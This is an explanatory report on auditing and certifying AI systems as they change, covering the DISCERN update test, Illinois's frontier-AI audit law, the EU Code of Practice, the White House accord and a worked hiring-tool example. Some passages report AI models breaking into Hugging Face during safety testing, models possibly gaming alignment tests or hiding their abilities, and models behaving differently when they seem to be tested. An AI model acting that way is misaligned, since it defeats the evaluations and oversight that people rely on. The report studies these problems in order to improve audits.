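| A minor code change that alters the system's behaviour | Repeats the tests on the affected components |
| A newly discovered vulnerability | Adds new tests and examines the affected components |
| Any code change to a critical component, or a new component | Writes a new certification model and runs all its tests |

In one example, an online shop has a certified service that calculates discounts and must respond within 10 milliseconds. The shop improves the service's database, and the change also makes another component behave differently. The scheme suspends the certificate, lowers the limit to 7 milliseconds to reflect the faster database, and runs all the tests. If the service passes, a new certificate replaces the old one. If it fails, the old certificate is revoked.

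The researchers tested the scheme on data from three applications, for streaming films, social networking and selling train tickets, each made of about 40 small services. They added simulated code changes to this data. In one set of experiments the scheme detected over 99% of changes, compared with 67% for an existing scheme. However, the existing scheme checked only code, and about a third of the changes in that set affected behaviour without any change in the code, so its lower score follows almost directly from the design of the test. The experiment is good evidence that certifiers should monitor behaviour as well as code, but it does not show how well the rules would work for a deployed AI product.

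The rules would also be harder to apply to a language model. A computer can measure response time precisely, but the model in a hiring tool is a critical component, so every new version would need the full set of tests under these rules. The certificate would be suspended during testing, and an employer that needed a valid one would have to stop using the tool. Some changes can be improvements, and Brecker and colleagues found that assessors have trouble distinguishing the changes a provider wants from those it does not. Instead of suspending the certificate, a certifier could flag it and let the tool run for a few days, provided customers could see the flag.

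### Why frequent tests raise false alarms

A certificate that depends on test results needs reliable alarms, but repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% level, each test of a tool that hasn't changed has a 5% chance of raising one. If a vendor's tool stays the same all year and is tested weekly, with each test independent of the others, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or about 7%. The vendor should expect two or three during the year.

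If every alarm suspended the certificate, customers would soon learn to ignore suspensions, but a vendor allowed to dismiss alarms as chance might dismiss a real one. Reusing the same test cases every week would make the results more alike and lower the 93%, but if those cases were unrepresentative, the vendor would get misleading results all year.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. If the vendor divides the 5% by 52 and tests at about the 0.1% level each week, the chance of any false alarm during the year falls back to about 5%. But the tests become slower to detect real problems. Suppose a tool normally makes errors in 10% of cases, the vendor checks 400 cases a week, and the error rate rises to 13%. An ordinary weekly test has a better than 60% chance of detecting the increase, so detection would usually take less than two weeks. The stricter test has about a 17% chance each week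 and would take about six weeks on average.

Sequential methods let someone check the results as often as they like without increasing the total risk of a false alarm. They also combine evidence from different weeks, so several slightly bad results can add up to convincing evidence of a problem.

A sequential test can be understood as a series of bets against a claim, such as "this update is no worse than the old version", with each new result settling one bet. Someone who starts with €1, never borrows and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long they play. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so the imaginary balance will probably never reach €20. If it does, the vendor can reject the claim. The risk of rejecting a true claim this way is at most 5% over the whole period, however often the vendor checks the results.

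### Testing an update only where it makes a difference

Checking whether a model made an error usually means paying someone to work out the correct answer. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) combines a sequential test with a way to reduce that cost. Its method, DISCERN, runs the old and new versions of a model on the same cases. If both give the same answer, right or wrong, the update has made no difference in that case, so only the disagreements can make the new version better or worse.

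Suppose a company will accept an update that raises its AI system's error rate by less than 1 percentage point. It runs the old and new versions on its ordinary cases and finds, after allowing for chance, that they disagree on at most 0.6% of them. Even if the new version is wrong every time they disagree, its error rate can be at most 0.6 points higher, so the company can approve the update without checking whether any of the answers are correct.

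If the versions disagree more often, people check a random sample of the disagreements. The number of answers they need to check grows roughly with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the largest acceptable increase in errors. If they didn't know where the versions disagree, it would grow with ρ/ε². For ρ = 10% and ε = 1%, the two expressions equal 100 and 1,000, so checking only disagreements cuts the work by a factor of about ten, although these are not the actual numbers of answers. Balachandran also proves that no other method can do much better.

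The method ends with one of two verdicts. "Safe" means the new version's error rate is less than ε above the old one's, and "regression" means the new version is worse. An update that is half a point worse could correctly receive either verdict, depending on which the evidence supports first.

Balachandran tested the method by replaying existing data through 785 pairs of old and new models, not in a live product. In the main experiments, the method caught 651 of the 660 runs in which an update raised the error rate by at least 2 points. It caught them within 5,000 cases, and half of the alarms came within 964. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the update was no worse. Among the harmless updates it could certify, 56% needed no checked answers. In the group with more frequent disagreements, it typically needed 327 checked answers, compared with 2,906 when people checked every case.

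Seventy of the pairs were language models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies rent. The mathematics does not depend on a model's size, but people must be able to score each answer as right or wrong. The language models in the experiments sorted texts into categories. The guarantee does not cover open-ended conversation, where a better and a worse reply may both be acceptable.

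The guarantee also weakens when the cases change over time. In simulations with sudden bursts of unusual cases, the method's 95% range missed the true average in 16% of runs. When the method restarted every 2,000 cases, the range missed in about 6.5% of those periods, close to the intended 5%. But each restart discards earlier evidence, so a small decline takes longer to detect.

### A year of updates

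A vendor that tests each of its updates at the 5% level faces the same problem as one that tests every week. Balachandran solves this by dividing a single 5% risk among all future updates. Each update's share could be proportional to 1 divided by the square of its number, so that the first gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly.

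This protects the vendor from wrong verdicts, but not from small declines that add up. With a tolerance of 1 point, eight updates can each correctly pass as safe even if each raises the error rate by 0.9 points. The vendor therefore also needs to compare each update with the last fully assessed version.

Both comparisons require the old model, which a supplier may already have withdrawn. If so, the vendor can only compare the old model's saved answers with the new model's answers to the same cases. It can't compare the two models on current applicants.

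When the old and new versions of a hiring tool disagree, the vendor cannot easily tell which was right, because it never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. It can still use the disagreements to calculate the most a bias figure could have changed. Suppose the old version shortlists 40% of women and 50% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.8. If the new version decides differently for at most 0.6% of each group, the ratio must stay between about 0.78 and 0.82. This calculation requires only both versions' decisions and each applicant's sex.

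Each DISCERN test also records the tolerance, the verdict and the evidence used, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. Balachandran suggests that these records could serve as evidence for monitoring under the AI Act, but does not claim that they would satisfy the Act. A notified body could use them to find out, among other things, how often the vendor's updates had failed, but Article 72 does not require the vendor to send them.

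## Audits of frontier AI developers

DISCERN works because people can score each answer as right or wrong. Frontier developers, however, sell their models for almost any task and replace them several times a year. Lawmakers who want outside checks on these companies have therefore mostly told auditors to examine the companies' safety practices and legal compliance, and to examine their models only indirectly.

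One reason to audit a company's release procedure rather than a single model is that the procedure can last longer. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for eight weeks. If an auditor spent three months testing a model with a life that short, customers could no longer get the model by the time the auditor reported on it. The company's procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release can stay the same for a year, through six such models.

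An auditor inside a company can also find problems that no test of a model would reveal, for example by reading internal emails. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report, based on OpenAI's internal emails, that staff concerns about the security of the company's models went unheeded months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

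However, a company that promised too little can pass such an audit by keeping all its promises, even if its newest model is dangerous.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, counts the computing used for any fine-tuning and other material modifications of an earlier model towards its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it would have a frontier model, although neither stage alone reached the threshold. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers, by contrast, counts only the computing power used for the modification.

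The $500 million revenue threshold for an audit is based on the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty would apply from about the start of April. A smaller company with an equally capable model has to publish some basic information about the model but does not need an auditor.

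The Act covers only catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

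The Illinois auditor would therefore not flag a language model for ranking women's CVs below men's, even if thousands of employers used it. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool cannot cite its model supplier's Illinois audit as evidence that the tool is fair.

### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains most of a large developer's safety duties. The central one concerns the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe, among other things, how the company:

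- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces that risk, and reviews whether the measures are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively itself
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the measures against them
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft
- handles the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

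The Act specifies the subjects but not the standards, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much or how many tests a model must pass. Two developers could publish very different thresholds and both comply, much as two vendors with different limits on bias can both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

This arrangement is defensible because the science of testing frontier models changes quickly, and a threshold that legislators chose in 2026 might be useless by the time of the first audit. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. A developer that commits to six weeks of outside testing before every release takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer framework avoids.

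The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real authority. This assessment of controls could be the most useful part of the report, because a company can follow every written step while its safety staff lack the power to delay a release.

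The audit does not cover every duty in the Act. The Act puts the reporting of critical safety incidents in a separate section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported each incident within the 72-hour limit. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor checking whether the company followed that description would probably come across any incidents it failed to report.

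#### Access and competence

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test models. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a model's capabilities requires access to the model, and the company could reply that its test records are enough. Under Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, an audit based on selected records and interviews would offer moderate assurance at best.

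Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, although AI auditors have not yet agreed on some of the basic ones. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but they do not need a licence or accreditation.

The rules on independence are stricter. The Act bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and requires the report to list the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them. But it does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design, and it is debatable whether a past consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". By contrast, the rules for certifiers of AI management systems forbid them from selling risk-management services to clients they audit.

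#### Publication and penalties

The company has 30 days from receiving the report to publish its summary and the redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to the redacted report. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

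The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit and does not specify the period it must cover. The developer must "annually retain" a third party, so it could hire an auditor early in 2028 and receive the report much later. Readers of a published report should check the dates of the evidence as well as the date of the signature.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The publicity from a bad report may worry most developers more than the fine.

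### A model released between two audits

If an auditor delivers a clean report in March 2028 and the developer releases a new model in June, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The release does not itself trigger another audit.

Every frontier developer's transparency report must give facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which could be not at all. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but the Act does not require a third party to examine each model.

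A developer therefore has to get an outside check before release only if it has promised one in its framework. The next yearly audit should then establish whether the developer kept that promise and followed the rest of its framework in June. By then, customers may have used the model for nine months or longer, or the developer may have withdrawn it.

The Act also does not require the auditor to examine every release. If a developer released six models in a year, the auditor could study two closely and read only the paperwork for the others. A good auditor would start with the model that scored highest on the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

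#### Who decides that a modification is substantial

A "substantially modified version" of an existing model also needs a new transparency report. The Act does not define the phrase, but it requires the developer to describe in its framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough for a new report.

Small changes can add up here too. Suppose a developer's framework counts a modification as substantial if the model correctly answers at least 20 more of 200 questions about producing dangerous pathogens. One update adds 15 correct answers and the next adds 13. Neither needs a new report if the developer compares each update with the version before it, but the second needs one if the developer compares it with the version in the last transparency report, because the total gain is 28. The Act does not specify which comparison to use, so a careful developer would state its choice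 in the framework.

Publishing the rule is an advantage over the AI Act, under which the vendor of a hiring tool can decide privately that an update is not substantial. In Illinois, outsiders can criticise a developer's threshold as too high and the auditor can check whether the developer applied it, but neither can make the developer lower it.

The rule on transparency reports may not cover changes to the systems around a model, such as safety filters. The Act defines a frontier model by how it was trained, so loosening a filter arguably does not change the model. Yet the filter may be what stops a user from getting help with a weapon. When Anthropic rewrote one of its filters to let through more harmless biology questions, it changed what customers could get from a model it had already released. An auditor would instead have to consider such a change as part of the measures described in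 the framework.

| Change between two audits | What the developer must publish or report | Does the Act require an outside check first? |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Transparency report, by the day of deployment | No |
| Further training that the developer considers substantial | Transparency report, by the day of deployment | No |
| Further training below the developer's threshold | Nothing | No |
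| Looser safety filter | Probably nothing, unless the developer treats it as a modified version | No |
| New model used only inside the company | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, sent to the state | No |
| Material change to the framework | The new framework and the reasons for the change, within 30 days | No |

The row on internal use matters because the Act counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it. A developer could therefore use a more capable model in its own research for months without publishing a transparency report. It must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This gives the state some information between audits, but the developer writes the summary, and the public cannot obtain it under the state's freedom of information law.

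#### Changing the promise

A developer can also change the framework itself. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing for biological risks before each release. It removes the promise on 1 June and releases a model without outside testing on 10 June. It has until 1 July to publish the new framework and explain the change. The next auditor, who measures the company against the framework in force on the release date, could correctly find that it complied.

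The duty to publish makes it harder for a developer to loosen its framework quietly. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the old and new versions, and the transparency report for the new model would have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Because the developer must review the framework at least once a year, readers should expect some changes and will have to judge whether each one reflects better knowledge or a wish to release sooner. An auditor could help by listing the year's changes to the framework next to the year's releases, although the Act does not require this.

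Employees may be the most important check between audits because they learn about a skipped test long before an auditor arrives. The Act forbids a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for addressing critical safety incidents who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Large developers must also offer these staff an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with anyone a report accuses.

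### The other two state laws

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. California's law also requires a developer to report on each new or substantially modified frontier model when deploying it, and a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. New York's amended law follows the same template. A developer that sells one model nationwide can probably use much the same documents in all three states.

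Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of compliance, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. In those states the public has the developer's own account of what it did, and an official who doubts it has to investigate. Illinois requires developers to publish their audit reports, so the other two states will also benefit from its audits. If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had ignored its framework when releasing a model, California's attorney general would have good reason to ask whether the company had also broken California's law.

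The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit requirement and certain other duties start a year later. These include the duty to write a framework. The duty to publish transparency reports has no later start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027. During that first year, large developers will have to summarise risk assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Those that already have a framework for California can use it.

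From January 2027, large developers must also keep a disclosure statement on file with the state and renew it every year, when the model changes ownership, and when the information in the statement materially changes. These are much clearer triggers for reassessment than "substantially modified", but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

### The EU's Code of Practice

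The EU ties more duties to changes in the model. Its AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter contains the rules on change.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a material change in how people use the model. They also include serious incidents and evidence that the original evaluations were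 less reliable than the signatory thought.

This trigger is broader than the one in Illinois. Giving an existing model the ability to run laboratory equipment leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer may conclude that it has not substantially modified the model under Illinois law. Under the Code, new tools can require an updated report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed model.

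The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. It waives this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. Even if a model has not changed, the company could have grounds to update its report if users discover dangerous ways to use the model long after its release.

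Signatories must also assess their overall safety framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they are not following it. They do this themselves, so the assessment is closer to Illinois's yearly review than to its yearly audit.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if the signatory searched properly and could not find qualified evaluators. Many updates will be small improvements on an earlier model, so the first exception could remove much of the independent testing.

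A developer that follows both the EU and Illinois rules would get two quite different outside checks. Before customers could use a new model, the EU's evaluators might test its ability to help with a cyberattack, but they would not normally check whether the company's board had received a warning from the safety team. The Illinois auditor could ask about that warning, perhaps ten months later, and might never test the model.

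### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments, set out in an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to introduce internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. The accord adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

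Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. A company that missed a deadline would face no fine, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

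These deadlines fall in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but would then have to judge controls based on its own advice. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committee may meet before they have found anything.

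The published commitments also do not specify how often an audit must take place. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive one report in the autumn of 2027 and consider the commitment fulfilled, even though it would have released several new models by then. The commitments do not require a reassessment when a company releases a new model either, although a company could agree to one in its contract with the auditor.

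The wording of the December statement hints at more continuous auditing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the internal team and the external auditor are "to monitor model safety". Under the September text, as Rugaber and colleagues describe it, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. That assessment could be done once, whereas monitoring a model would mean returning to it as it changes. The companies have not publicly committed to either reading, and which one applies will depend on contracts that outsiders may never see.

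#### The auditors' own standards

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticised the accord for leaving out rules that make an audit credible, including who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls and agree on a scope that left out the greatest risks. A customer who read only the conclusion could mistake the resulting favourable report for a thorough one.

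Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an independent review of each assessor's work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, as the article discloses. The criticism is still sound, and anyone can check it against the published commitments. The Illinois legislature evidently saw the same problem, because its Act regulates fees, financial interests and competence.

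Some of Desai's remedies suit audits of a company better than tests of a model. An experienced financial auditor knows how to establish whether a control operated throughout the year, but may be unable to tell whether a model hid its abilities during a test. A technical evaluator may have the opposite strengths, and Desai acknowledges that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Six companies are due to hire auditors by the same day, and few people have experience in both kinds of work, so some of the first audit teams will probably be weak in one of them.

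The accord may eventually affect the Illinois audits. Under the Act, the state can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as substitutes, and a developer that meets a designated standard counts as complying with the Act to that extent. But the federal document must require independent audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord requires nothing, so it should not qualify as it stands. If Congress or an agency turned it into binding rules that met these requirements, the state could designate them and developers could follow them instead.

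### An outside reviewer returns to a risk report

An outside reviewer with enough access could correct a developer's assessment before the next yearly audit is due. For example, the reviewer could correct a risk report's estimate of how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. That estimate matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one and prepare for the next.

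METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained access to internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

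No test of a particular model version would have uncovered this, because the finding concerns the company's rate of progress, which an outsider can estimate well only with internal data. Even a live certificate of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would have changed only if its conditions had included the pace of research.

The public might be unable to check the reviewer's reasoning. Evidence of how a developer speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, so the developer would have good reason to redact it, much as the Illinois Act lets developers redact trade secrets. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer's judgement about the most important evidence, which makes the reviewer's independence and competence more important.

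No US state law required Anthropic to allow METR's review. Under the EU's Code, a developer that received a similar finding would have to consider whether it materially undermined the justification in its Model Report and, if so, update the report. The Illinois Act has no such rule for transparency reports and requires a new one only for another new or substantially modified model. It does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that kept repeating its old estimate after an outside reviewer had shown it to be wrong would find that exception much harder to use.

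## Fixed dates, change triggers and continuous checks compared

An employer that buys a hiring tool is unlikely to have an organisation like METR studying the vendor's internal data, so what the employer learns about the tool during the year depends on which audits and certificates apply. The example below puts one invented tool through five schemes at once to show how they differ.

### One hiring tool through a year

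Suppose a vendor puts a new CV-ranking tool on sale in New York and Paris on 1 January 2028. The tool sends each CV through an API to a supplier's language model. The model writes an assessment of each CV, and a smaller component that the vendor trained turns the assessments into a ranking. New York's law applies to the customers because they shortlist the candidates ranked highest.

The tool starts the year with a bias audit that puts the impact ratio for women (their selection rate divided by men's) at 0.90. The vendor has also done its own conformity assessment under the AI Act, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and has bought a private product certificate with outside tests every quarter. Finally, it uses ETSI's continuous auditing method to recalculate the impact ratio every week. Then four things happen:

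- On 15 February the vendor edits the prompt so that the model writes shorter assessments.
- On 15 May the supplier redirects the model's name to a successor.
- On 15 August the vendor retrains the ranking component.
- On 15 November a client starts using the tool to rank its own employees for promotion.

| | February: prompt edited | May: model redirected | August: component retrained | November: used for promotions |
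|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nothing before the next yearly audit | Nothing before the next yearly audit | Nothing before the next yearly audit | Notice to the employees; the January audit arguably still counts |
| AI Act | New self-assessment, if the edit affects compliance and the vendor had not planned it | Probably a new self-assessment, if the vendor notices | Arguably nothing, if the first assessment described the retraining | Arguably a new assessment by the client |
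| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, if the change is significant | Risk assessment, if the vendor notices and the change is significant | Risk and impact assessments, if the change is significant | Nothing until the vendor learns of it |
| Certificate with quarterly tests | Outside test by 1 April | Outside test by 1 July | Outside test by 1 October | Outside test by 1 January, but only of hiring |
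| Continuous audit | Weekly measurement continues | Weekly measurement continues; new approval of the measures once the vendor knows | Weekly measurement continues | New measures for promotions once the vendor knows |
| Who knows on the day | Vendor | Supplier | Vendor | Client |

The November change is the hardest to classify. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) treats screening employees for promotion as an employment decision, so the client needs an audit no more than a year old. The January audit meets that deadline, although it does not cover how the tool ranks existing staff. Under the AI Act, Schnurr's retailer probably needed a new assessment when it extended its tool to promotions, but it had also added video analysis and attendance data. This client has not changed the software, so it has a better argument that it has not modified the system at all.

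Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the tool every week, and it always shortlists half of the men. The share of women it shortlists starts at 45%, falls to 44% after the prompt edit and 38% with the new model, then rises to 41% after the retraining. The impact ratio therefore goes from 0.90 to 0.88, then 0.76, then 0.82.

| Check | First look at the new model's results | Women the new model had ranked by then |
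|---|---|---|
| Weekly measurement | Late May | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Quarterly outside test | 1 July | Nearly 7,000 |
| Yearly bias audit | January 2029 | 13,000 before the retraining, and more after it |

The yearly audit might still not reveal the problem. An auditor who pooled the whole year's records would report a ratio of 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold, and readers would not learn that the tool had spent three months at 0.76. The vendor's own monitoring under the AI Act would have caught the drop only if the vendor had chosen to track selection rates.

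### The argument for audits triggered by changes

The example seems to favour auditing a system when it changes instead of on a set date. That argument has three premises:

1. An audit describes the system that the auditor tested.
2. Systems change at times that have nothing to do with the audit calendar.
3. Someone can recognise the changes that matter in time for an auditor to act on them.

An audit describes only what the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about a frontier developer can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to lose their value and findings about a company's governance as the slowest. Findings about controls such as logging and access restrictions fall in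 between.

Changes also don't follow audit schedules. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or more than three times between yearly audits. Risks can also change with how people use a model. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

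The argument is weakest where it depends on someone recognising the important changes in time. A rule that requires an audit after a change cannot set a deadline if nobody knows when the change happened. In the example, the vendor could have found the May redirect in a changelog, if the supplier kept one. If the supplier had instead altered a default setting and kept the same name, it might not have announced or dated the change. Facchini's repeated audits of GPT-4.1 found differences of this kind, and no outsider could tell when they began or what caused them.

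Small changes can cause trouble too, even when they don't add up to a steady decline. In August the vendor compares the retrained tool with the version it replaces and finds the impact ratio has risen from 0.76 to 0.82. The vendor could honestly describe the update as a fairness improvement that needs no review, but the ratio is still well below the 0.90 in the audit report.

The vendor also has an interest in avoiding a new assessment. It pays for the assessment, may lose sales while it is going on, and under the AI Act decides for itself whether one is necessary. A vendor can honestly decide that it isn't, because an edit requesting shorter assessments sounds minor, and most such edits probably are.

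However, the vendor also has a reason to watch for changes because, as Brundage and colleagues note, companies want to avoid making their products worse by accident. This incentive applies to faults that customers complain about. If the new model had started ranking accountants as nurses, the vendor would have heard about it the same day. An employer that sees only the shortlist is much less likely to notice that it includes a few fewer women than it would have in April.

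There is also some doubt about which event should trigger an audit of a frontier model. Outside testers usually start work shortly before release. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. An audit triggered by release would come too late to prevent such harm.

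A change trigger can use a measured difference, so that nobody has to judge in advance whether a change is important. If the impact ratio moves more than a set distance from the audited figure, the auditor returns, whatever the cause. This works for changes with no known date and leaves the vendor less room to call a change minor, but it depends on continuous checks of the ratio.

### The case for fixed dates

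A yearly audit is predictable, so the vendor can budget for it and the auditor can assign staff. Internal auditors in most industries also work on fixed schedules. Gomez and colleagues describe the usual practice as reviewing high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three.

Dates are also easy to enforce. An inspector can apply the one-year limit in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York just by reading the date on the report. It would be much harder to decide whether a prompt edit had affected compliance.

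The best argument for fixed dates, though, is that they don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a change. The auditor who arrives in January 2029 will examine the tool whether or not the vendor ever learned about the redirect. If the auditor also breaks the year's records down by month, which takes almost no extra work, the drop in May will be obvious. New York could make its yearly audits much more useful by requiring this breakdown.

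Full audits are hard to run often enough to shorten the long wait. Gomez and colleagues find that audits more frequent than once a year are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries. Each one takes several weeks and needs interviews, documents and follow-up from the people being audited, who are often also responsible for safety. If an audit takes six weeks, four a year would occupy the safety team for 24 weeks. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve more frequent audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. The quarterly tests in the example avoid most of this burden because the testers only send the tool some CVs and do not need to interview anyone.

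### The case for continuous checks, and what can go wrong

Weekly measurement would have revealed the new model's effect after it had ranked one or two thousand women, far fewer than under any other scheme in the example. It can also be less work for the people being audited, because software collects the logs they would otherwise have to find and send.

Continuous auditing requires software that someone has to build and maintain. Gomez and colleagues regard this approach as the most technically demanding of the options and the least mature, and they note that internal audit teams often lack the necessary skills. The audit software also needs auditing, and if another program does that, someone has to check that one too.

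A more serious problem is that a weekly test can become a target. Brundage and colleagues list this among the main risks to audit standards, under the name Goodhart's law. Once compliance depends on a measure, the company works on the measure rather than on what it was supposed to represent. Suppose the vendor tests its tool every week on the same 5,000 CVs and keeps any adjustment that raises the impact ratio. After a year, without anyone cheating, the tool may do very well on those 5,000 people and no better than before on anyone else.

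Frontier developers face the same suspicion. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly worries that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game alignment tests, which try to measure whether a model will act as its developers intend.

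Auditors can protect their tests to some extent. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting marker data in a test so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on it. Auditors can also replace a leaked test, but this can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI systems, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so ten would cost up to $1 million before any testing.

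Keeping a test secret does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore send test CVs through the same channel as real applications and make them look just as untidy.

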